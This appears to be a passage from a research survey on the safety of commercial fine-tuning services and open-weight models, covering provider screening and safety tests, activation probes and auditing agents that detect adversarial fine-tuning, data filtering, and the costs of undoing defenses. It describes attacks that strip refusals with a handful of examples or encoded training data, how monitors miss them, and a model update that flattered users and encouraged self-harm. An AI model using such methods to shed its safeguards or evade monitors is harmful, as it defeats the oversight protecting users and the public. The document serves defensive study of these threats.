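| Screening of uploads | Moderation API and a GPT-4 system | Four harm categories, with a severity limit for each job |
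| Training options | Listed models and methods, a few settings | Listed models and methods, a few settings |
| Test before release | 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | Simulated conversations in the same four categories |
| Filters during use | Risk classifier for GPT-5 and later models | Filters on prompts and answers, which customers can adjust |
| Account review | Warning, then loss of access | Automated systems and staff look for patterns of misuse |

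Customer checks are limited. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer needs an Azure subscription and a project, and an ordinary user can train a model but only an owner can deploy it. Because a company decides who its owners are, this restriction protects the company from its employees more than it protects the public from the company.

The limits on training options are also loose. Both companies require at least ten training examples, the same number that Qi and colleagues used to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The minimum is meant to ensure quality, and Microsoft warns that so few examples won't noticeably change a model, though they can remove its refusals. Microsoft lets customers set the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, even though gentler settings reduce accidental damage to safety. It also tells customers to use the same system message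 in training and in use, the opposite of Lyu and colleagues' method for preserving refusals.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a fine-tuned model before release, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, sensitive data, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. If too many test answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks, one on the data before training and one on the model afterwards. Both cover violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, and customers can't change the thresholds.

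The four categories Microsoft lists do not include fraud or malware, which were among the subjects on which benign fine-tuning weakened refusals most in the 2023 experiments. Microsoft may test for more than it lists, but a model could pass a test limited to those four categories and still readily help with fraud.

A threshold test can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a provider sends 100 harmful prompts to each tuned model and blocks the model if more than five answers fail. A model with a long-run failure rate of 4% has a 79% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 8% has an 18% chance. More prompts would reduce both errors, but they wouldn't remove the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between training runs that differed only in the random seed.

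After a fine-tuned model is released, Azure filters the customer's prompts and the model's answers, and blocks requests that exceed the severity limit. Microsoft lets customers configure all these filters, so they are a weaker safeguard against the customer than the fixed tests before release.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company handles dangerous requests to GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. These individual blocks currently concern biology and chemistry. The process does not cover the models that OpenAI offers for supervised fine-tuning, which are all versions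 of GPT-4.1. OpenAI still applies its general usage monitoring to them and runs the same safety tests on them as on all fine-tuned models.

### Google and Amazon

Public comparisons that include Google and Amazon give much less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025. Google then offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.0 Flash through Vertex AI, and Amazon Bedrock offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model. For both, the comparison records only that "safety mitigations are in place". That doesn't show whether either company screens uploads, tests the tuned model or reviews accounts, so it isn't enough to rank the four services.

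Offering only older or smaller models is a safeguard too, since less capable models give less dangerous help once corrupted.

### Honest customers who fail the checks

Some legitimate datasets look harmful because of their purpose. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a fine-tuning job that failed because the responsible AI (RAI) check found violent material in data for a classifier. A classifier that detects violence has to be trained on examples of it, and Ayala wrote that removing them wasn't a useful option. Microsoft had already allowed the organization to change its content filters, but that permission didn't cover the training check.

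Other customers can't tell what they did wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer said that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for its newer models, although GPT-3.5 accepted the same data and the public moderation tool flagged none of it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer said that they had repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests, which the first had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, which suggests that the fault was in the test. These individual complaints don't show how often the checks go wrong.

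### Why a good screen mostly stops honest customers

Even an accurate screen produces many such complaints if malicious jobs are rare. Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. A screen that catches 99% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones stops about 10 bad jobs and about 1,000 good ones. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

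P = b d / (b d + (1 − b) f)

where b is the share of all jobs that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens to the same 100,000 jobs as the screen changes.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs stopped | Honest jobs stopped | Flagged jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
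| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate here. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,010 jobs the first screen flags would need about 250 hours to find ten malicious ones. This assumes that 10 in 100,000 jobs are malicious. If 1% were, half of the first screen's flags would be correct.

Many fine-tuning jobs accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a flag may correctly identify a less safe model even when the customer meant no harm. A provider could repair the model instead of refusing the job.

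### Monitors that read activations

Some attackers hide harmful content in encoded text that neither a person nor an ordinary filter recognizes. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tests a defense that examines the model's activations. A model that has learned a code still has to represent what an encoded message means to answer it, so the provider may be able to find harm in the activations that isn't visible in the text.

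Their monitor is a linear probe, a very small classifier. In its usual form, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

A linear probe estimates the probability that a request is harmful as p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations at the request's last token, w and b are learned from labeled examples, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and h = (3, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is 0.92. The provider can block requests above one threshold and send those in a middle range for review. The probe adds little computation because the model already produces the activations.

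Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary datasets and on data using seven encodings. They trained one probe on activations from models tuned on four of the encodings and several ordinary datasets, and kept the other three for testing. One of those three belonged to a family absent from the probe's training data. The table compares the probe with other monitors. For the attacked models, the test included only harmful requests, so accuracy there is the detection rate.

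| Monitor | Lowest accuracy, benignly tuned models | Lowest detection rate, attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9% | 0% |
| A separate frontier model from 2024 | 83.0% | 45.8% |
| The tuned model judging its own inputs | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| Activation probe | 99.6% | 96.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of over 99%, but the probe's detection rate on one of the held-out encodings was 96.8%. The second and third monitors did better on some encodings than on others. The separate frontier model caught every harmful request in five of the seven encodings but missed more than half in another, although its instructions were to watch for encoded messages.

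A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar encodings, but training it on one family of encodings as well improved it greatly. The provider therefore needs examples of at least one such attack in advance. Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction in the activations that best predicted harm and trained a second probe on what remained. It worked almost as well, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect as they repeated this for about 100 directions. Harm seems to be spread across many more directions than refusal was in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues. This could make the signal hard to erase, but Youstra and colleagues note that any one probe may miss harm that lies along other directions.

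The evaluation did not include adaptive attackers. Even an attacker who can only upload data influences the activations that the probe reads. The results are good evidence that the probe generalizes to new encodings, but they don't show how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

### Auditing agents

Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that checks judging each training example or answer on its own cannot be enough. The activation probe is such a check because it scores one request at a time, and Youstra and colleagues left Davies and colleagues' attacks for future work.

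Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried judging the whole fine-tuning job before release. Their auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, can use tools to read training examples, get a summary of the entire dataset, run code, and put the same question to the tuned model and the original. It can also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something it found in the data. After about 20 turns, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

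Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original shows what the customer's training changed. Reading the training data first can reveal a backdoor that ordinary safety tests would miss.

Egler and colleagues ran eight attacks from earlier papers and five benign fine-tuning jobs through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Basic content moderation of the training data detected none of the attacks. With each set of tools, the auditor examined each job 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs. The table shows the detection rate at two false-alarm rates.

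| Auditor's tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% |

With all its tools, the auditor detected every type of attack at least once, and it often explained how the attack worked. It found encoded attacks by working out the code from the training examples. Its detection rate was lowest for a model trained on number sequences that a misaligned model had produced, which contain nothing that looks harmful.

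More tools did not always help. The headline figure of 56.2% is also unreliable. With 100 benign audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, so the gap between 6.2% and 56.2% depends on a single high score for a benign job. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and these 100 covered only five models. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take around 30,000 benign audits with no false alarms. The 49.4% from the two-level method, which did not use the adapted test, looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on that one audit.

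Of the 100,000 jobs above, the auditor with all tools would stop 5 or 6 of the 10 malicious ones and about 1,000 honest ones. A provider might save effort by auditing only the jobs that a simpler screen has flagged, but basic moderation would not have worked as that screen because it missed all eight attacks.

Some of the false alarms had a basis. A model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues also note that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, so a single harmful answer isn't enough to flag one. They chose Sonnet 4 as the auditor because Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text or material about weapons of mass destruction.

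They expect attackers to try to confuse or mislead the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

### Watching accounts over time

A monitor that often misjudges single requests can still identify malicious customers reliably over many requests. Suppose that a monitor flags 1% of an honest customer's requests and 20% of a malicious customer's, and that the provider acts only when at least 8 of a customer's 100 requests are flagged. If the flags are independent, the provider would act against a malicious customer more than 99.9% of the time. It would act against an honest customer about 8 times in a million, or about one in 100,000 honest accounts.

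In practice, false alarms aren't independent. Ayala's classifier would produce violent text all day, and a crime novelist or a security company might too. A provider can partly correct for this by comparing an account with its stated purpose or with other customers in the same business. The approach also fails against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. OpenAI's rule about repeated high-risk requests follows the same logic and has the same weakness.

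This sort of review requires the provider to keep records, which customers have good reasons to resist because their training data may contain medical notes, legal files or trade secrets. Microsoft runs its fine-tuning evaluations in private workspaces in the customer's region, doesn't store training data for the evaluations, and keeps only the decision on whether the customer may deploy the model. This limits what a leak could expose, but the evaluations also leave little for an investigator who later wants to compare several uploads from one account.

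Monitoring how people use a model intrudes further on privacy. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* says that automated systems and Microsoft staff analyze prompts and answers for harmful content and signs of misuse. At the 2023 launch of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning, ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reported that OpenAI would keep data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Keeping data only briefly limits the privacy risk, but an attacker who spreads activity over several months may leave no complete record. OpenAI recommends hashing user identifiers, such as email addresses, into codes so that it can recognize returning users without learning who they are.

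Auditing every job costs much more than running inexpensive activation probes. The two-level method needs at least ten audits per job, or a million for 100,000 jobs, and Egler and colleagues say its cost must fall before providers can easily deploy it. Small fine-tuning jobs are very cheap, so a thorough audit could cost more than the training it checks, and the provider would have to absorb the extra cost or raise prices for everyone.

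False alarms are easier to accept when the response is mild. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs more checks, so an honest user waits a few extra seconds. Blocking an individual identifier is much harsher, because OpenAI says it currently can't reverse such a block. At the error rates measured so far, an automated flag justifies a second test or a human review, but not a permanent ban by itself.

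## Whether a durable defense is possible, the argument to 2026

Researchers disagree about whether an open-weight model can have a durable defense, one that still works when the attacker chooses the data, method and length of training.

### The attacker moves second

Zloczower and colleagues base the pessimistic case on the fact that the defender commits to a defense before releasing the weights, while the attacker decides how long to train afterwards. Defenders can train for longer too, but the attacker can always choose a larger training budget. A durable defense therefore has to hold at budgets beyond those its developers used to build and test it. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks, and all of them left the defended model more harmful than at release. These results fit the argument but can't prove it for every defense.

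The attacker can also retry without limit, because a failed attack ruins only one copy of the model. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on attacking neural networks, which observed that few realistic attackers have the resources for 100 steps but not 1,000.

Another pessimistic argument is that a model that can learn new harmless tasks can probably learn harmful ones too, because fine-tuning lowers its error on whatever examples it receives. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. This must be true in the extreme case, because an attacker can replace the defended weights with random numbers and train a new model from scratch. For the same reason, no defense can make an attack require more work than training from scratch. But the argument doesn't establish whether "enough" means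 five steps or five million, so it doesn't show how far below that limit a real defense must fall.

### What the trade-off theorems prove

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, formalize part of the pessimistic case. They consider someone who wants to fine-tune a model for a task while keeping it safe. They define the safety gap as the model's average error on safe answers minus the lowest possible error, and the capability gap as the same difference for the task.

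In one strategy, the fine-tuner adds the error on safety examples, multiplied by λ, to the error on the task. The original safety data is often secret, so the fine-tuner uses a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove that

capability gap ≤ λ Σ D(x) KL(x), with the sum taken over prompts x that appear in both datasets

D(x) is the share of the safety data that prompt x makes up. KL(x) measures how much the safe answers to x differ from the answers the task calls for, and is zero if they are the same. If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, and KL is 2 for each of them, the capability gap can be at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The limit on the safety gap has one part that shrinks as 1/λ and another that depends on how badly the substitute data matches the original. Raising λ therefore strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the capability guarantee.

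In the other strategy, the fine-tuner keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safety-trained model. Then

safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L ε

where L is the fastest rate at which the safety error can change in that region. If L is 3 and ε is 0.1, the gap grows by at most 0.3. The matching limit on the capability gap doesn't contain ε. But a model confined to a tiny region can hardly improve, so that limit can hold only if the region is large enough for a useful training step.

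The theorems for the first strategy assume that the model never gives any answer a near-zero probability, that it can reproduce the ideal answers, and that training finds the exact optimum. The second strategy needs the errors to change smoothly near the starting weights. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

The larger limitation is that all four results are upper bounds on how much safety or capability a fine-tuner can lose, so they don't show that any loss is unavoidable. If no prompt appears in both datasets, the first bound is zero for every λ, so under these assumptions a model could learn the task perfectly and stay safe. Mathematics problems and requests for dangerous help rarely overlap, so the theory is more encouraging for hosted services than the paper's title suggests. The theory also doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who would set λ to zero and ignore any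 limit on distance.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory only indirectly. They trained Llama 2 7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and treated Orca as the safety data. The results followed the predicted pattern; for example, fine-tuning on code edits, which overlap little with Orca, gave the smallest capability gap. But the experiments measured prediction error on ordinary instructions, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

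Tests that actually measure safety show no fixed tradeoff between safety and accuracy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA, which projects suspicious weight updates back toward the directions of safety training, made Llama models safer but less accurate on four datasets. On one of those datasets, Safe LoRA made a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters both less safe and less accurate.

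### Raising the price

Supporters of better immunization want undoing a defense to cost more than the attacker's next-best option, as Henderson and colleagues did in 2022. The price an attacker faces is then

min(undoing the defense, removing the safeguards of another model, training a new model)

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) produced the largest recent increase in the first of these. They trained models from scratch on text with the most medical fifth removed, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the millions of tokens of fine-tuning this took.

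| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Suppression hardly affected the largest model's predictions on general text, though the suppressed model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone. The growth with size is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a gentler setting for the largest. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over a finer filter that removes individual medical words disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

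A twentyfold increase is still tiny, because 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the attack takes about 40 seconds on one GPU and costs about four cents, up from a fraction of a cent without the defense. The ceiling is the cost of training the same small model from scratch, about $400, which is 10,000 times higher.

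Defenses added after pretraining face the same problem. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Counting steps may also overstate how hard an attack is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Suppose the first run costs $500 in time and equipment to set up, and each step costs half a cent. An attack of 100 steps then costs $500.50 and one of 10,000 steps costs $550, so a hundredfold increase in steps raises the total by only about 10%.

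Attackers can still use models such as Llama 3, whose safeguards cost only a few dollars to remove, which further limits the benefit of a defense. Defending a new model therefore withholds only the capabilities that these easily corrupted models lack. If a corrupted older model gives correct help with 50% of dangerous requests and the new model could do so with 60%, even a perfect defense of the new model withholds only the 10-point difference.

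Making harmful fine-tuning harder does more good if the defended model is much more capable than the alternatives, or if most publishers defend their models. Otherwise the benefit lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without the defense.

### Knowledge the model never had

Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards which only suppress dangerous knowledge remain weak. The alternative is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They evaluated the models on versions of WMDP, the exam on hazardous subjects, which covers related background knowledge rather than actual threats.

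They searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cut the share removed to 4.96%. Running both the list and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

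The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, of fine-tuning on text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the defenses added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid representation rerouting, one of those defenses.

The attack was still cheap. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. They treat a run of this length as enough to undo the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as the longest attack their models resisted, so full recovery may cost more.

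Data costs could matter more than computing costs. Making the WMDP collection and its tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think gathering good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The attackers in their experiments had this text from the start, and nobody knows how much worse an attack would go with text collected by an amateur.

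Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on models that predict protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of pretraining weakened the models on those proteins but hardly affected them on others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79 and took roughly 0.25% to 0.4% of the computation used in pretraining. Their attackers also had exactly the data that the filter had removed.

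How long a filtered model stays ignorant seems to depend heavily on how researchers measure its ignorance. The filtered model with 1 billion parameters in *DETER* caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The two studies used different models and subjects, but they also used different tests. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, while *DETER* measured when the model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, which a model may do by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers before it learns many facts.

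Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data also offers little protection if someone later supplies that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when the information is easy to find, people could look it up themselves, so the model adds little. This is less convincing for a task that requires combining many sources, where a capable model could save a novice a great deal of work.

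Filtering training data does not protect refusals of requests that need only common knowledge. Writing a threatening letter or a hateful joke takes only ordinary language and some understanding of people, which any useful model must have. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

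Between these cases are subjects where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, such as computer security, where defense requires much of the same knowledge as attack. Filtering has also had mixed results on science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study in which data filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and concludes that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a niche topic. A filter that checks documents one at a time may also miss knowledge spread across many of them, because models can sometimes infer facts that no single document contains.

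### Control outside the weights

Others expect the most reliable protection to come from keeping the weights on the developer's servers. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

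The clearest difference between hosted and published models is that a hosted provider can respond to a problem, and no result about fine-tuning defenses changes that. But the provider may not notice the problem in time. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested missed almost half of the attacks at its best setting. The provider also loses control if someone steals the weights, and the model then needs the same built-in protection as a published one.

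Some proposals fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping them on the developer's servers. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the servers slows the model down. It could make the model run only on approved hardware, which many users don't have. It could publish encrypted weights, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. The developer can also release a model to a small group first and watch how they use it, though this protection ends with the full release.

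Filtering can also support outside control. A provider could host a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject and let only trusted users connect it to a database on that subject. Other researchers have trained models to keep this knowledge in a small set of weights, so the developer can delete those weights from the public version and offer the complete model to vetted users.

### Experiments that could settle the disputes

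Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could measure, and the table lists a possible experiment for each. For safety, the experiments could all use harmless stand-in subjects, as *DETER* did.

| Disagreement | Experiment | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders keep up with attackers' budgets? | Build one defense with 1, 10 and 100 times the training, and have outsiders try to undo each version | Whether the attacker's cost rises as fast as the defender's |
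| Must safety cost capability? | Fine-tune one model by many methods on tasks that overlap to different degrees with harmful requests | Whether any method keeps full safety and full accuracy |
| Does missing data stop attackers? | Ask teams to teach a filtered model its missing subject without the removed documents | How much they spend, compared with teams that have the documents |
| Does ignorance last longer in larger models? | Filter one subject from models of many sizes and attack them all with the same stopping rule | Whether the cost grows faster than the cost of pretraining |
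| Does ignorance matter if the model can search? | Give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tools and the same long tasks | Whether the filtered models fall behind |
| Does hosting stop more misuse? | Give testers equal budgets to attack one model, first through a monitored service and then with its weights | How often each group gets useful harmful help |

There is partial evidence on two of these. PATCHER's developers got diminishing gains from longer simulated attacks, which favors the pessimists, but they tried only a narrow range. Results on model size conflict. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning relative to pretraining before they recovered, while an earlier study of filtered language models by Rathi and Radford found the opposite. The search experiment may matter most for models that work as agents, and *Open Technical Problems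 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that nobody seems to have run it directly on large models.

Other parts of the dispute are about values. Open weights let outsiders study a model, run it privately and depend less on a few companies. Two people could agree that removing a model's safeguards costs $5,000 and still disagree about publishing the weights, because one worries about a few well-funded attackers and the other about losing independent research.

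## Whether developers should offer fine-tuning of their most capable models, 2023 to 2026

A company that keeps its weights private still has to decide which models its customers may fine-tune. OpenAI expanded its fine-tuning service for about two years, then began to close it in May 2026.

### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI already let customers fine-tune versions of GPT-3 when it added GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. It estimated that three passes through 100,000 tokens of training data would cost $2.40, and promised fine-tuning of GPT-4 that fall. According to OpenAI, the older GPT-3 service ended on January 4, 2024, and customers lost the models they had tuned with it. OpenAI reported in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organizations had tuned hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024.

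Access to GPT-4 fine-tuning widened slowly. Zhan and colleagues got access in 2023 through OpenAI's red-teaming work, and by July 2024 Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* listed GPT-4 fine-tuning as a public preview. Access widened most on August 20, 2024, when OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced fine-tuning of the company's flagship model for developers on every paid plan. Training cost $25 per million tokens, with a million free tokens a day for the first month.

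OpenAI was more careful with reasoning models. It began offering reinforcement fine-tuning, in which customers supply a scoring rule instead of answers, as a research program in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. When OpenAI released the method more widely in 2025, it limited access to verified organizations and to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that on the same day the company let any paying customer use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, its smallest and cheapest model.

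OpenAI never widely released fine-tuning for GPT-5. Its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) described a private beta with dozens of customers in October 2025, ahead of a planned wider release. In May 2026, a customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the only models available were versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning.

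### The wind-down

OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new users on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it extended the restriction to any organization that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI retired o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, along with customers' tuned versions of them, on October 23, 2026. It will do the same with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on January 5 will have about nine days to use the result. OpenAI announced these retirements three months ahead, though its policy normally promises six months' notice for generally available models.

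OpenAI's public timeline gives no reason for ending fine-tuning, but the company gave one in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI agents and benefits if companies move away from fine-tuning, but the quotation is OpenAI's own. One customer, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI was saving money, and another thought it was short of computing capacity.

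None of this is evidence of a safety motive, and OpenAI's explanation seems plausible. In 2023, the company recommended fine-tuning for terse answers, replies in a chosen language, consistent output formats and a brand's tone, and a newer model can do most of that from a prompt. The explanation fits reinforcement fine-tuning less well, because OpenAI had been adding features to it only seven months earlier, for specialized tasks that a better-written prompt may not solve.

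### What other companies offer

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and has continued to offer fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI. In February 2026, AliciaFrame announced that current Azure customers could continue fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that from April Microsoft would be the only provider to offer this. The table gives each company's latest documented position, which in most cases dates from several months before December 2026.

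| Company | What customers can tune | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, existing active customers only | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, several open-weight models; GPT-5 with approval | May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini models, through Vertex AI | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Claude models from Anthropic, through Bedrock | May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models | 2025 |

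Microsoft's list for supervised fine-tuning also includes Llama, Phi and Mistral models, and the Azure OpenAI documentation adds gpt-oss-20b, one of two open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025. The Google and Amazon entries are based on one line from Sawers, who doesn't say which model versions are available. If Claude 3 Haiku is still the Claude model that customers can fine-tune on Bedrock, as it was in July 2025, Anthropic has not let customers fine-tune its best models.

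Thinking Machines is a different case because its service, Tinker, gives customers close control over training and lets them download the tuned weights. The underlying models are already public, so if the company refuses a suspicious job, the attacker mainly loses the convenience of rented computers.

### Reasons to offer it

The commercial argument for offering fine-tuning is that customers can adapt a model to their own needs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match the untuned GPT-4 on some narrow tasks, and that early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90%, which makes each request faster and cheaper. In 2024 it pointed to Cosine, whose programming assistant ran on a tuned GPT-4o and resolved 43.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time. Distyl, another customer, scored 71.83% on a test of writing database queries,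 where people scored 92.96%. OpenAI chose both examples and didn't report how the same products did with an untuned model, so it's unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to the scores.

Researchers' access to fine-tuning services has been more valuable than the companies probably intended. Qi, Zhan, Betley, Egler and their colleagues all ran experiments through OpenAI's service. Betley's group could have found emergent misalignment in an open model, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also showed it strongly. But researchers had to be customers to discover that ten examples got past OpenAI's screening, or that its filter still passed Zhan's dataset after an update. When OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January, outsiders will lose this way of checking a closed provider's claims unless OpenAI makes separate arrangements for them.

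The remaining argument for offering fine-tuning is that customers who are turned away go somewhere with less oversight. As Sawers notes, anyone can still tune open models cheaply. A company that moves its customer-service bot from a tuned GPT-4.1 to a tuned open model loses the provider's data screening, safety tests and usage monitoring, and may not replace them. This is a good argument in the case of honest customers, who seldom notice when tuning accidentally damages a model's safety. It is unclear how many would move. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the monitoring company Arize, who thinks a small elite trains its own models more than ever while everyone else now works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

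### What an attacker gains

For a malicious customer the displacement argument works differently, because an attacker can try the hosted service and fall back on an open model if that fails. Let k_h be the share of dangerous requests that the hosted model answers correctly once its refusals are gone, k_o the same share for the best open model, and m the chance that the provider stops the attack in time. The hosted service then adds

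extra help = (1 − m)(k_h − k_o)

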